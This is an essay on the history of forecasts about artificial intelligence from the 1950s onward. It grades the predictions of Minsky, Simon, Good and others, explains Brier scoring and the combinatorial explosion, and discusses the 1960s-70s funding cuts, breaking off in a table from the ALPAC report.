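# Wrong predictions about AI, from the 1950s to 2026, and why they have rarely cost their authors

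## Minsky's 1967 forecast and what it takes to call a forecast wrong

Since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began in the 1950s, researchers, and later the heads of companies, have predicted when machines would play championship chess, drive cars or do the whole range of human intellectual work. Many of the predicted dates passed before machines could do these things. In recent years, machines have also reached a number of goals well before forecasters expected. Either way, forecasters have rarely suffered much for their mistakes.

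One of the most quoted of these forecasts comes from Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the field's founding meeting, and co-founded MIT's AI laboratory in 1959. On page 2 of his 1967 book *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*, Minsky listed machines that played games, worked on abstract mathematical problems and dealt with ordinary language, and called them "the beginnings". He then wrote: "Within a generation, I am convinced, few compartments of intellect will remain outside the ..." Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reproduces the forecast in full.

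Popular versions of Minsky's sentence leave out the middle. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus joined the first three words to the last clause without marking the omission. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the magazine American Heritage, has the same short form, and a web post, *This week in The History of AI*, also changes the word order. The philosopher Brey (2001) paraphrases Minsky as predicting that "all of AI's important goals" could be realized within a generation. These changes matter because "I am convinced" is the only clue to how sure Minsky was, and "few compartments" implies that some would stay out of reach, which Brey's "all" does not.

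An endnote in Dreyfus and Dreyfus also misdates the book, giving 1977 instead of 1967. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". With the wrong date, the two critics could write that Minsky's mood "changed completely in five years", when the gap was fifteen.

### Grading the sentence

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, or probably will, by a stated or implied date. To grade one, a reader needs its horizon, the time from when it was made to the date it names, and a resolution criterion, a test fixed in advance that decides whether it came true. Forecasts often lack one or the other. At a 1961 panel discussion quoted by Muehlhauser, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could "eventually" read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These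 are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The bet had a decent criterion but lacked the horizon Pierce was asking for, whereas Minsky's 1967 sentence gives a rough horizon with hardly any criterion.

The deadline is the easier part to settle. People commonly take a generation to be 25 to 30 years, which puts the deadline between 1992 and 1997. Minsky (1967) opens the preface of *Computation* by remarking that people had "within a single generation" found themselves living alongside computers. Electronic computers dated from the 1940s, so that generation was some 20 to 25 years long. A later interview suggests a longer period. In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2010), Minsky recalled that the Dartmouth group had hoped for machines more or less as smart as a person in "maybe 30 or 40 years". Forty years from 1967 is 2007. AGIRecord's *minsky-1967*, an entry on a website that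 tracks such predictions, uses thirty years and sets the deadline at 1997, which is a fair choice.

"Substantially solved" is much harder. The reading closest to the whole sentence is that machines would do nearly every kind of intellectual work about as well as people do, which is more or less what human-level AI means. On this reading the forecast failed, whether it fell due in 1992, 1997 or 2007, and the best evidence is what Minsky himself later said. When the science writer John Horgan visited MIT in May 1993, Minsky blamed AI's falling fortunes on "physics envy", the wish to reduce the brain to simple formulas (Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*). Ten years later, in rick++'s online thread *"father" of A.I. bashes kids* (2003), Minsky wrote that CYC, a large hand-built store of everyday knowledge, still held far too little to compete with a child of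 two or three. In the 2010 interview he said he knew of no machine that could answer a question that required knowing that one can pull something with a string but not push it.

Minsky was a harsh judge of colleagues whose methods he disliked, so this testimony deserves somewhat less weight. In a 2003 speech, reported by *Wired* and picked up by Slashdot, he called AI "brain-dead since the 1970s". Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, called the remarks "surprising and disappointing", but he was defending the field's recent progress, not claiming that machines had caught up with people.

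On a weaker reading, the forecast requires only that machines gain some ability in almost every compartment of intellect. Minsky recalled in the 2003 thread that by the 1980s programs could recognise spoken sounds, printed characters and faces, and answer questions in specialised fields. Nobody can settle whether recognising printed characters brings reading into "the machine's realm" without a list of the compartments and a pass mark for each, and the book gives neither. If some ability is enough, part of the forecast was already true when the book was published, since Minsky's own examples of "the beginnings" would count.

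A defender could also read "the problem" as a scientific one, which researchers might solve on paper before anyone built the machine. Minsky sometimes spoke this way. When he was asked in 2010 how hard it was to build an intelligent machine, he said that he didn't think it was so hard and that he had written two books on how to do it. Nothing that happened by 1997 or any other year could prove this version of the forecast false.

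A vague forecast can hurt the forecaster as well as help. Martha Pollack, then executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, complained in the 2003 *Wired* article that once researchers solve a problem, people see the solution as "just another computer system". Critics who stop counting a task as AI once it is solved can always say the forecast has failed. A criterion written down in 1967 would have held both Minsky and his critics to the same test.

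In 2010 Minsky said of the early hopes, "I still think that could have happened." He explained that the great laboratories had disappeared, companies could no longer start projects that took ten years to pay off, and universities had stopped hiring his students. Some of this may well be right. But the 1967 sentence contains no condition about budgets or jobs, and a forecaster who adds one after the due date has replaced the forecast with a claim about what would have happened under other conditions. The date is also part of the forecast, so the demanding version of Minsky's sentence was wrong, whatever machines can do sixty years later.

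### Putting a number on confidence

Right and wrong are crude grades, because they treat a cautious guess and a confident announcement alike. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes confidence into account. For a single yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

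score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Someone who gave a 90% probability to an event that didn't happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

| Probability given | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

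Because the error is squared, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability they really believe. If they believe the probability is q but announce p, they should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Their announcement affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. A researcher who privately thinks the odds are even but tells a funder 90% should expect a score 0.16 worse than if they had said 50%.

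However, one miss proves little about a forecaster. Events given a 90% chance should fail to happen one time in ten, and a person who made a hundred such forecasts and missed ten would average 0.09, a good result. The score is most useful over a long record.

Minsky's sentence can't be given a Brier score because it states no probability. "I am convinced" might mean 75%, which would score 0.56, or 99%, which would score 0.98, and a grader would have to invent the figure. The British mathematician I. J. Good had made a forecast that was easier to score in 1965. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century, and defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Good's claim was bolder than Minsky's, but it has a date, a definition and a minimum probability.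 It failed, so its score must be worse than 0.25. It would be 0.26 if Good meant 51%, and 0.36 if he meant 60%.

At the other extreme, Muehlhauser found a 1981 article in which Minsky was asked when a truly intelligent machine would arrive. Minsky quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's answer of "four to 400 years", a forecast that nobody can call wrong before 2381.

### Errors, overpromises and false claims

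A failed forecast does not by itself show that its author did anything blameworthy. In an honest error, the author believed the forecast and was mistaken. An overpromise is a forecast that someone used to win money, support or attention and that turned out too optimistic. The two overlap, since people often raise money on forecasts they sincerely believe. A false statement about what a machine can do now differs from both, because anyone with access to the machine can check it immediately.

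Minsky's 1967 forecast looks like an honest error. It appeared in a book that he had used in earlier versions with MIT students for several years. His aim in the preface was to teach them the theory of what machines can compute, and he did not ask for funds. But he also gave a reason for caution there that he then ignored. He explained that nobody could catalogue what machines can and cannot do, partly because the methods were "developing much too rapidly" for anyone to draw useful conclusions from the results so far. That makes his conviction about the next 25 years odd, though it suggests overconfidence rather than bad faith.

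In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, Minsky described advising the makers of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which came out in 1968. Asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001, he remembered answering that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they were saying. That doubt is hard to reconcile with an AI problem "substantially solved" by 1997. Minsky told the story after he knew how things had turned out, so he may have remembered a better answer than he gave. Or he may have meant less by the 1967 sentence than readers have assumed.

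Minsky's laboratory could be frank about its programs when it asked for money. The *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, submitted to the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, said that on tasks requiring any understanding of space, time or people's desires, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". That sentence doesn't show that the proposal as a whole avoided overpromising, and Patrick Winston, a former student of Minsky's, remembered the period less favorably. He told *Fortune* in 1982 that in the days when money for AI was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The field's name may also have contributed to the exaggeration. The *Preface to the Issue, "Artificial Intelligence"*, in the journal *Daedalus*, argues that the term implied a machine might soon replicate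 human intelligence, and that without it there would have been less incentive to build such a large research enterprise.

The clearest false statement from the period about what AI could already do came from a journalist. In 1970 *Life* magazine claimed that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth. According to a later history that Muehlhauser cites, Shakey could barely navigate straight corridors. The *Life* article also attributed to Minsky a far more extreme forecast than the one in his 1967 book, and Minsky denied having made it.

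### What a wrong forecast could cost, and whom

A mistake of this kind could harm its author's reputation, career, finances or legal position. Colleagues and the public may stop believing the author. The author may lose posts or students, or journals may reject their papers. A funder may withdraw, or a company's value may fall. The author can also face legal consequences if a court or regulator finds that a statement misled people who paid money because of it.

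The consequences of a wrong forecast depend partly on who funds the work. A research grant usually demands no finished product, so a disappointed funder's main recourse is to refuse the next one. A government contract specifies work to deliver, and the agency can cancel it. Private investors may lose their whole stake in a company. Public shareholders carry the same risk and can sue over misleading statements, within limits. Minsky's laboratory depended on grants and government contracts, and the timing favoured him. The ARPA proposal covered 1970–1971, so officials could judge it on that year's programs, but the 1967 forecast would not fall due for another two decades.

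The penalties also did not fall on those who had exaggerated most. Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a device that learned to sort patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections, and in the late 1950s he called it a machine "capable of having original ideas". In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a colleague at MIT, published a book on the limits of such devices. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Rosenblatt lost his research funding and had trouble getting his work published, though he had been much clearer about what his machines could not do than Minsky was about his own programs. Hubert Dreyfus had quarrelled with Minsky's approach since the 1960s, so he was not a neutral judge, but Minsky clearly fared better. He received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1969. When Horgan interviewed him in 1993, he still had an office at MIT and still expected that people would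 soon build machines able to surpass them as scientists.

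## The predictions of 1954 to 1972

When Minsky published his 1967 forecast, other researchers had been predicting when machines would become intelligent for more than a decade. Most had just seen a computer do something new and extrapolated from that. The computers had usually done what their makers reported, but on problems small enough to handle with a few rules and a short list of cases.

### The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration

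On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM jointly demonstrated machine translation at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The computer used six rules and a dictionary of 250 words and word-parts. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials.

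Accounts differ on the number of sentences. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), gives "more than sixty", while many later histories give 49. John Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, traces the lower figure to a 1967 article in which Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who wrote the rules, listed 49 sentences. Hutchins added examples from newspapers and a 1966 government report and reached 65, some of them near-duplicates. Most were about chemistry, such as making starch from potatoes.

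The rules worked through code numbers that Garvin attached to dictionary entries. Russian puts the words for "major general" in the opposite order, so *gyeneral* carried the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the computer read a 110, it looked back for a 21 and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order. For other codes, the computer chose between two possible English words by checking a neighbouring entry.

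Dostert told the audience that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he predicted that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". Cuthbert Hurd, who headed the project at IBM, expected a special translating machine within three to five years. *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported Dostert's estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. It added that the machine would eventually cope with a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and went home to do housework. Hutchins found this prediction in no other newspaper and thinks it was probably Ubell's own.

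Dostert's forecast should have come true between 1957 and 1959. On any ordinary reading it failed, though the words "may well be" and "important functional areas" leave some room for argument. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the results of machine translation "only mediocre". In 1966 a government committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and US funding for the work ended.

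Hutchins's reconstruction of the program explains the failure. Each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, and the rules depended only on nearby entries. Russian has no words for "the" and "a", so Garvin chose sentences that hardly needed them. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative. In one, codes on several entries served only to make the computer print "site" instead of "place of target". Members of the Georgetown group later denied that the demonstration was a trick, and Hutchins largely accepts this for the chemistry sentences, since the same rules would have handled others of the same pattern. But for the general sentences, Garvin had written codes to fit the particular words. A hundred more rules of that kind would have covered only a hundred more special cases, so Dostert had no good basis for the estimate.

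Dostert called the event "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights. With this comparison, he acknowledged how little the machine could do but implied that more capable machines would follow.

### Rosenblatt's words and the newspapers'

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, wanted a machine that learned from examples, so that nobody would have to write its rules. Rosenblatt (1958) described the design in the laboratory's magazine. Light-sensitive points feed signals through random connections to a layer of "association units". Half of these units push the machine towards one response, say "square", and the other half towards "circle". The machine gives the response with the stronger total signal. Each time a unit is active, its output grows a little stronger. During training the experimenter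 shows a square and forces the response "square", and the active units on that side gain strength fastest. A new square tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the machine is likely to answer correctly.

Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 association units on each side, and after training on 100 squares and 100 circles, the machine should recognise a shape it had seen before 92% of the time and a new one 85% of the time. He reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer had confirmed the theory's main predictions.

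In his opening paragraph, Rosenblatt announced a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The version he had simulated could not do this. When left alone, it drifted towards giving the same response to everything. He had a mathematical proof that the problem would disappear if the strengths of the units decayed over time, but simulations of the improved version were still under way. He expected a working model within a year. He also foresaw later machines that could read handwriting, obey spoken commands and translate speech, though he qualified most of these predictions with "in principle" or "possible". He warned against expecting practical applications "in the immediate future" and wrote that the next stage might take two years or ten.

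In July 1958 the *New York Times* called the perceptron the "embryo" of a computer that the Navy, which funded the work, expected to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Writers often attribute this sentence to Rosenblatt. *The machine that learned too early* (2026) separates it from his own quoted remarks, in which he said that "in principle" perceptrons could reproduce themselves on an assembly line and be conscious. The newspaper turned his remark about what was possible into an expectation and attributed it to the Navy.

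Rosenblatt (1962) complained about the coverage in the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics*, where he compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that the perceptron was a model of the brain and not primarily an invention for recognising patterns. His complaint was only partly fair, because his own 1958 article had suggested automatic pilots, library research and a robot passenger for spacecraft. He admitted that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour.

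Most of Rosenblatt's claims have no date, so nobody can grade them as forecasts. He and his colleagues built a machine, the Mark I, which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* describes as a room-size grid of 400 light sensors. Much larger networks that also learn by adjusting the strength of connections now read handwriting, follow spoken commands and translate. He was therefore closer to right about the direction of research than most of his rivals, although he died in 1971 and did not see these results.

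### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, were much more willing to put dates on their predictions. On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to planning and management. The text appeared the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), with a note that the two men had produced the content jointly.

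They called a problem well structured if someone could state it in numbers and a known method would solve it in a reasonable time. Most decisions managers face are not like this, because the goal is vague or no such method exists. People handle them with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten the search for an answer but don't guarantee one. Simon told the audience that researchers had begun to program computers to use heuristics too, and that intuition, insight and learning were therefore "no longer exclusive possessions of humans".

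The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from Simon, including his evidence. One program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music, which "a competent judge" told Simon was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few" and then made four predictions for the next ten years.

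| Prediction for 1967 | Grade in 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | Failed: no program was close to master strength | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Failed | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem that people had posed in the 1930s; AI systems proved more important results in the 2020s |
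| A computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Probably failed: a few pieces attracted interest, but no general acceptance followed | Hard to date, since Simon did not say which critics or how many |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" | Failed | Still false, though programs became one common kind of theory |

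Simon gave no probabilities, so the four predictions, like Minsky's, have no Brier score.

Retellings have distorted the chess prediction. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* says Simon predicted that a computer would beat "a grand master", which is much easier than winning the world championship. It also reports his later remark that he was off by a factor of four, since it took 40 years instead of ten. A chess specialist whose recollections appear in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* places the speech in 1956 and calls it an inaugural address. The specialist had read about the chess program behind the prediction and laughed at it, explaining, "I knew too much about chess."

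People usually quote the psychology prediction without its second half, which also counted any "qualitative statement" about a program. That could cover almost any theory that compares thinking to processing information, but "most theories" was still too strong a claim. Simon and Newell were in effect predicting that other psychologists would come to work the way the two of them did. They and their colleague J. C. Shaw had presented a problem-solving program as a theory of human thought (Newell, 1958), and were modifying it to predict in detail how people behaved in a laboratory. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the speech drew heavy criticism from psychologists and from mathematicians, including Richard Bellman. A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that printed the speech offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions."

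None of this hurt the two men's careers. They shared the Turing Award in 1975, eight years after the deadline for their predictions. The citation, which Newell and Simon (1976) reproduce, praised the idea that people's thinking can be described as the handling of symbols. Simon also received the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Both committees were rewarding good research, and its quality did not depend on whether a computer had won at chess.

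### Why success on small problems did not carry over

The best-developed program behind the speech was the Logic Theorist, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had written to find proofs in elementary logic. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which the statement would follow in one step. If it found none, it switched to a simpler statement and tried again. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. Mathematicians already knew all of these theorems, and the proofs were short.

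Length was the difficulty, because the possibilities multiply at each step. If every position offers b choices, looking d steps ahead means considering about

b × b × … × b = bᵈ

sequences. A chess player has some 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million sequences. Looking ten moves ahead gives about 2.8 million billion, which a computer checking a million every second would need 87 years to get through. Researchers called this growth the combinatorial explosion.

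Heuristics were supposed to keep the number of possible sequences manageable. Suppose a rule of thumb keeps only the five most promising moves in each position. There are then only 5¹⁰ sequences of ten moves, or just under ten million, which a computer checking a million per second can search in about ten seconds. But the rule sometimes discards the best move. If it keeps the best move nine times in ten, the chance that the best line survives all ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A mediocre rule can therefore look excellent on short problems, because its errors add up only over many steps.

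Translation has the same difficulty. A six-word sentence with two meanings per word has 64 readings, which a few hand-written codes can sort out. A twenty-word sentence with three meanings per word has about 3.5 billion. A 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the belief that anyone who gets a simple program to work is already on the way to building a useful machine with real intelligence.

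In chess, faster hardware eventually made up for much of this. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction thirty years late, relying on far more search than any human player could do. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. Simon had hoped instead to understand how people think, so he deliberately built human limits into his programs, as a profile in Omni (1994) explains.

Some early researchers also treated chess as a measure of general intelligence. According to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, they believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Given that belief, it is easier to understand Simon's closing claim in 1957 that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. By 1997 a machine played chess better than any living person, but it could do almost nothing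 else.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He made it in a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, so the deadline was 1980. Many accounts date the forecast to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book.

In the essay's next sentence, Simon turned to the jobs that people would keep. He relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Suppose a machine can do 100 calculations or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can do one calculation or five repairs. The machine is better at both, but each hour it spends on repairs means 100 fewer calculations, so it makes sense to leave the repairs to the person. Simon expected people to keep rough manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds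 of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face.

Muehlhauser concludes from this passage that Simon may not have been predicting human-level AI. That reading is possible, but Simon's argument doesn't require it, because comparative advantage still leaves people with jobs when machines can do everything, as the example shows. Simon also separated the technological claim from the economic one, opening one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". He did not expect mass unemployment, as is popularly believed, but he did make the technological forecast, which had plainly failed by 1980.

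Few people quote the economic half of Simon's essay, which fared much better. The economist Richard Langlois found in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". Simon had said that people's lasting strengths would be the flexible use of the brain, of the senses and hands, and of the legs on rough ground, and machines have mostly taken over tasks with a well-defined structure.

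### The quotation in *Life*

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about the Stanford robot Shakey. It quoted Minsky as predicting that "in from three to eight years", so by 1978 at the latest, there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself to genius level within months.

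Minsky denied saying this. According to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky objected at once, and one describes a long written rebuttal. In an interview for a 1997 book, he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, supported him, saying that many of the direct quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. Raphael added that Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated it to him because they were changing computers throughout his visit. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and invented the claim that the robot was fit to spend months alone on the moon.

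Minsky's other statements from these years also make the quotation doubtful. In 1967 his timescale was a generation. He described MIT's robot project to the trade magazine Electronics (1967) simply as an attempt to build a robot that could orient itself in the physical world and act on it.

Minsky may well have said something optimistic that Darrach made stronger. In 1961 he had said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He later claimed that around 1970 he had shared McCarthy's estimate of "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy giving it before 1977 or of Minsky using it before 1981. Muehlhauser had not found a copy of the rebuttal either, so it is unclear whether Minsky rejected the whole statement or only the dates. But the article is so unreliable that a disputed quotation from it should not count as Minsky's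 forecast.

### I. J. Good's moving date

I. J. Good made at least three forecasts besides the one from 1965, which was easier to score than Minsky's. Muehlhauser's collection of them shows that Good changed his mind in print.

| Year | What Good expected | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1979, with a range of 1972 to 1989 |
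| 1962 | Machines that could take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine, "c. 1994 ± 10" | 1994, with a range of 1984 to 2004 |

The 1959 estimate applied only if someone built the brain within a hundred years, which Good considered likely but not certain. In 1962 he also estimated the cost at about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. The targets differ somewhat, so the table does not strictly show revisions of a single estimate. Still, his central date moved 16 years later in the eight years from 1962 to 1970.

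Unlike his contemporaries, Good gave ranges of dates, defined his terms, and pushed his prediction back before the old date had passed. He was still wrong, because his last range ended in 2004 and no one had built an ultraintelligent machine.

### Dreyfus and the other sceptics

Hubert Dreyfus made the fullest contemporary attack on this optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that the field repeatedly succeeded early on simple tasks and then stagnated, and that its researchers were mistaking the early success for progress towards intelligence, much as alchemists had misread their first results. A good chess player, he wrote, notices the important part of the board without counting through alternatives. A listener uses the situation to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, often without being aware of the other readings. Programs of the time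 had to list the possibilities and search them, so they were limited by the combinatorial explosion. Dreyfus also reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program.

AI researchers mostly ignored the report. According to Muehlhauser, those who did answer often misrepresented it in ways that anyone could detect by checking the original. Seymour Papert wrote a long rebuttal at MIT in 1968, subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*. A year earlier Dreyfus had lost a game to Mac Hack, a newer MIT chess program, which greatly pleased his critics. The defeat showed that programs had improved since 1960, but it had little bearing on whether searching through moves would lead to general intelligence.

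Dreyfus invited misreading by often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the kinds of program then in use. Taken literally, the broader claim is much harder to defend. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report he judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Some historians disagree and consider Dreyfus badly informed. On the forecasts themselves, Dreyfus was clearly closer to the truth than Simon.

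People within the field also had doubts. Shannon had attended the Dartmouth conference. At the 1961 panel where John Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, Shannon said that a computer can imitate any process that can be described exactly, and that nobody could describe the brain that way. In 1963 he expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from brain-like networks in that time without a breakthrough in the study of the nervous system. He thought machines that might take over were "a long way in the future". These forecasts have held up well, though heuristic programming advanced less than he hoped. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. He expected people and computers to work as partners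 in the meantime, which he said "may be 10 or 500" years.

### Were the optimists typical?

The famous forecasts come from a few people. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published predictions of human-level AI and found only five that the earliest AI scientists made before 1971. The vast majority of early papers contain no forecast of how fast the field would move. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, and later authors had less reason to quote them, so the surviving record probably makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

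John McCarthy, who founded the AI project at Stanford in 1963, seems to have shared Simon and Minsky's hopes. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote that McCarthy had aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 2006 McCarthy said that the Dartmouth meeting had disappointed him because "AI is harder than we thought". Though few, the optimists included the leaders of the field's main American laboratories, so their opinions carried disproportionate weight.

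The earliest survey of the field dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50 (the figures are rounded). So only about a quarter held a view close to Minsky's, and the largest group expected to wait until after 2022. No machine met the description by 2022, so well over half of the respondents were too optimistic, but the most common answer was also the most accurate.

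The survey has two weaknesses as evidence about the earlier period. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so a firm belief and a guess count equally. By 1972 the translation projects had failed and Simon's deadline had passed, which may have made the respondents more cautious than they would have been in 1957. Muehlhauser knew of no other comparable survey from before 2005, so the views of ordinary researchers in the most hopeful years are largely lost.

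## The funding cuts of 1966 to 1980 and who bore them

Between 1966 and the late 1970s, several government sponsors cut their spending on AI research. The failed forecasts of the years before were one cause, and histories of the field often treat the cuts as punishment for them, but the Vietnam War and a quarrel over one laboratory in Edinburgh also contributed. The people who had made the most famous forecasts lost comparatively little.

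### How ARPA chose whom to fund

In the 1960s most American money for AI came from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who expected people and computers to work as partners, was the first head of its computing office. He believed in "funding people, not projects". He and his successors gave large sums to a few researchers they trusted and let them decide how to spend the money.

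In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh describes how ARPA funded AI. The agency held no formal competition, asked for no specific results, and gave most of its AI money to MIT and Stanford. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA. He went back to MIT to run Project MAC, the ARPA-funded computing project that included Minsky's group, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. Haigh admits that this looks "a little too cozy by modern standards", but the same methods also produced computer graphics, timesharing and the beginnings of the internet.

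Under these terms, a missed forecast did not breach any agreement, because the agreements did not include forecasts. But the laboratories depended heavily on the goodwill of a few officials, because they needed expensive computers, had almost nothing to sell and had few other possible sponsors.

### What MIT promised in 1970

Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* lists three practical aims that one of these laboratories offered in return: machines that could see and handle objects, programs that understood ordinary text and stories, and better tools for applied mathematics. Minsky and Papert hoped for a vision system that could make sense of a desk littered with books, pens and telephones, but they admitted that existing systems worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows or reflections.

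They gave no date for human-level AI. The nearest thing to a dated forecast is a footnote warning that ARPA's projects would need better mechanical hands within two or three years.

Minsky and Papert's best example was a program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student, that discussed a set of toy blocks in English and moved them about on a screen. Their proposal includes a long and impressive conversation with the program, but they warned that it used most of the program's vocabulary, and that the program would not do as well if the operator "change[d] the subject". The organisers of the 1954 translation demonstration had not told their audience in such detail how they chose their examples.

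In the proposal's boldest claim, about common sense, Minsky and Papert were "convinced" that a powerful intelligence could find its way in the real world with the equivalent of less than a million statements. By the mid-1990s CYC, a hand-built store of everyday knowledge, contained roughly a million, and in 2003 Minsky still rated CYC below a small child. The estimate was probably much too low, although CYC's builders may have chosen the wrong statements or the wrong way of using them.

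Elsewhere the two men were almost gloomy. They wrote that AI faced "a serious crisis of identity" and that they could hardly make plausible conjectures about many key problems. An ARPA official who read this in 1970 could not fairly have complained later that MIT had promised a thinking machine.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

Sponsors had already lost patience with machine translation. In 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA got a committee of experts, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to advise them on it. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait to win his bet, chaired it. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

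According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee agreed that the government could support machine translation research either as good science or because it would soon save money or meet a practical need. The committee then judged machine translation only on practical grounds. A favourable verdict was unlikely on those grounds because the United States had plenty of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month.

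ALPAC (1966) compared what the government paid for translations from Russian:

| Method | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Government staff translators | $40 |
| Air Force machine translation, corrected by people | $36 |
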